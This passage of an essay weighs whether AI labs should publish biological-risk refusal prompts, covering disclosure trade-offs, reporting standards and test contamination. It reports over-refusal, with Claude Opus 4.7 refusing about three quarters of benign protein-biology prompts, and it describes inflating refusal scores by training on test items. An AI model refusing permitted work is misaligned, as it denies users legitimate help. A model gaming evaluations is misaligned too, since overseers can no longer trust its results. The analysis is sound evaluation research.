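Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuses that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or that a publication adds little to what is already available. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is good advice for new expert prompts, since ten organisations could each release a few that look harmless and together reveal a great deal. It seems too strict for Young and Moody's bank, whose prompts were already public word for word.

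Defenders benefit when a prompt exposes a failure they didn't know about. They gain little from another crude request, but a specialist's question may get through a filter that has blocked all the crude ones. By Bostrom's reasoning, attackers would also learn more from the specialist's question.

Some weaknesses are hard or impossible to fix after disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A hazardous prompt can expose a laboratory bottleneck as well as a fault in a model, and the developer can fix only the fault by retraining the model.

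We can combine these questions in a simple calculation. As before, let q be the chance that an attacker would think of the right question and a the chance that asking it produces a usable answer. Suppose publication helps developers improve their models' refusals, so that a falls to a′. A share r of attackers also read the published list and no longer need to think of the question. Their average chance of getting a usable answer changes from

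q × a

to

a′ × [q + r(1 − q)]

Publication therefore makes the public safer only if

a′/a < q / [q + r(1 − q)]

Suppose each of the bakery's rivals has a 20% chance of thinking to ask about step 7, and one in ten of them would read the list. The right-hand side is then 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, so better refusals have to cut the rivals' chance of getting an answer by more than 29%. If all of them would read the list, the cut has to exceed 80%. But if each already had a 95% chance of thinking of the question, a cut of just over 5% would be enough even if they all read the list.

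Permissive models make large cuts unlikely, since an attacker can download one that is already available. Sharing the prompts only with vetted developers keeps r near zero, so any improvement in refusals is a gain. This works less well if attackers mostly use models from developers who failed the vetting or never applied. In that case a hardly changes, because secrecy has kept the prompts from the developers whose models most needed better refusals.

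Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They discuss AI research in general and have no data on prompt sets. They also leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a publication that reduces security may still be worthwhile.

### Missing details that aren't dangerous

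*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research institute Epoch AI, examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. It found that companies described many of their own tests so briefly that readers could not check the results. Outside the public benchmarks, readers rarely knew how one company's model would score on another company's test. Four of the eight had released nothing to show whether they tested for biological risk.

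One of their examples comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and one threshold for serious concern seemed to be five times that, or 125%. Anthropic could have given the range of possible scores without revealing anything to an attacker, but it didn't, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone could reach the threshold.

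Ho and Berg accept that companies omit some details to avoid information hazards, but they doubt this is the full explanation. Companies also leave out who did the red-teaming and how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result could bring further safety restrictions. Swire argued in 2001 that companies with market power and government agencies tend to hide more than is good for society. In later work, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, he separated security reasons for secrecy from commercial ones such as protecting trade secrets. Keeping a set of expert prompts private could serve both purposes, and an outsider can't easily tell which matters more to the owner.

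This criticism is a better argument for describing tests properly than for publishing the questions. Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP, even though WMDP's questions are public and SecureBio restricts access to VCT's. VCT's public description covered who wrote the questions, what they measured and how experts scored. Ho and Berg also thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, despite the gaps in the company's report.

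### Describing a test without printing it

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for such descriptions. They consulted 23 experts and settled on 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. A company should state, for example, how many questions the test has, how it checked their quality, which safeguards were active and how people scored on it.

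A company should also publish at least one question with a sample answer. It can black out major parts of it, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The company gets full marks only if it states whether the example is typical of the test. None of the criteria requires a company to publish all its questions.

A company loses no marks for omitting a detail that is too sensitive to print if it shows the detail to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and includes that organisation's statement in the report. OpenAI could have done this for the private biology questions in its gpt-oss model card, and it could have printed the number of long-form questions in any case.

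McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard for tests of what a model can do, but it would suit refusal tests too. BioTIER's nine sample prompts would probably score half a point under it, since Marshall and colleagues don't say how they chose them.

An independent reviewer can assure readers that the questions exist and suit their purpose. The review does less to settle a disagreement about which questions are dangerous, because the reviewer may share the writers' assumptions. The field is small. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-wrote both STREAM and BioTIER, and Luca Righetti co-wrote STREAM and worked on the trial with 153 novices. This overlap doesn't suggest bad faith, but a mistaken idea of what counts as hazardous could survive several rounds of review by people who learned it from one another.

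Righetti also co-wrote *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026), a June 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Its seven recommendations include that companies test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, give results for each category of biological risk and report how often they block harmless prompts. It also recommends that they report separately on each major way of using a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

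A shared benchmark doesn't have to be public. Every large developer could run BioTIER under SecureBio's access terms and publish its scores. To avoid revealing where a model is weak, developers could publish results for broad categories and give detailed results to an independent reviewer.

Small developers would gain less from this arrangement. SecureBio runs some private tests on developers' behalf and reports only summary statistics, so that nobody can train a model on particular tasks. A small company might learn that its model refuses 40% of dangerous requests without learning which ones it answers. A large company could hire specialists to find out. The small one would have to rely on public prompts or have a model write new ones, and neither is likely to draw on much unpublished laboratory experience.

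### One model, two refusal rates

Two tests of Claude Opus 4.7 show why it matters whether readers can see the questions. The model refused 76.6% of the benign prompts on RefusalBench, but only 21.3% of the BioTIER prompts that any user should get an answer to. The first result suggests that the model is nearly useless for ordinary biology, while the second suggests that it answers most harmless questions.

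Chance can't explain the gap of 55 percentage points. RefusalBench has 47 benign prompts and BioTIER has 144 permitted ones, so the particular selection of prompts might typically shift their scores by about 6 and 3 points, respectively.

The instructions probably don't explain it either. Weidener and colleagues told every model that it was a helpful computational biology research assistant. When they tried four other versions of the instructions on 36 prompts, the refusal rates of the Anthropic models they tested varied by at most 6.7 percentage points.

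The most likely explanation is that the prompts differ. RefusalBench's benign prompts are requests for work on human proteins, such as a plan for designing a molecule that binds to a drug target. BioTIER's permitted prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual. A filter that reacts to technical requests about proteins would block many more of the RefusalBench prompts. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals had the same reason code, which they think points to a few standard refusal messages rather than reasoning about each case.

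A protein engineer who doubts the 76.6% figure can read all 47 prompts and decide whether a model should answer them. If the prompts are routine, as their source database suggests, Claude Opus 4.7 has a serious over-refusal problem in this field. If some look risky, the engineer can identify them and recalculate the score.

Readers can't do this for the 21.3%, because Marshall and colleagues print only three of the 144 permitted prompts. They report that the refusals were concentrated in themes close to the boundary, and conclude that the safeguards are too strict there, not across biology in general. If the prompts were spread evenly over the 24 themes, 60 would be in the ten boundary themes. The refusals amount to about 31 prompts, so the model could be refusing about half of the boundary prompts and none of the others. Readers would need to see those prompts to judge whether this is over-refusal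 or reasonable caution.

Testing procedures can also affect a score. NTI (2026), a security organisation, plans a working group on biological tests that will examine how to compare results. In its project overview, NTI notes that a result describes one version of a system under one procedure, and that changing either can change the score. Researchers could separate the effects of the prompts and the procedure by running both prompt sets under both procedures. Anyone can attempt the two of these four combinations that use RefusalBench's prompts, but only SecureBio and the organisations it approves can run the other two.

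SecureBio could test both prompt sets under both procedures without releasing anything. If Claude Opus 4.7 still refused about three quarters of the RefusalBench prompts under BioTIER's procedure, the prompts would account for most of the gap. SecureBio would need to run all four combinations at about the same time, since companies can change their filters within weeks.

### Keeping a test from the models

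Prompts can be withheld to avoid contamination, which occurs when a model trains on the test questions. This reason for secrecy applies even if the prompts are harmless, just as a school locks up its exam papers before the exam although nobody thinks they are dangerous.

Suppose a model refuses 60% of dangerous prompts it has never seen. If its developer then trains it on half the prompts in a refusal test, and it learns to refuse all of those, its score on the test will rise to 80% even though it is no better at recognising danger. A set of 100 prompts that the developer has never seen would still give a score of about 60%, with a typical error of 5 percentage points, and would show that the 80% was inflated.

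SecureBio holds back some prompts for this kind of check. It also puts canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text, in its files so that anyone can search for them to see whether a test has leaked or ended up in training data. When it runs private tests for developers, it doesn't give them the solutions or scoring information.

This use of secrecy is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. SecureBio can publish how a test works and hide only the questions, as a cipher's users publish the method and hide the key. The comparison works best when the questions are easy to replace. Anyone can generate new RefusalBench prompts from public databases, but replacing BioTIER's would take another round of work by specialists. New questions can restore a test's accuracy after a leak, but any hazardous facts in the old ones would remain exposed.

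Contamination also complicates the case for publishing prompts to help small developers. If they train on a public set, as advocates of publication hope, nobody can use the same prompts to measure how well the training worked. A publisher would have to keep some prompts private for testing, even if every prompt were harmless.

An organisation that withholds its prompts only to stop contamination from distorting scores could publish them once it stopped using the test, as schools often do with old exam papers. If it considered the prompts hazardous, it would have to keep them private even then. SecureBio could show how much of its secrecy is about hazard by announcing how many of BioTIER's 542 prompts it would release when it retires the test.
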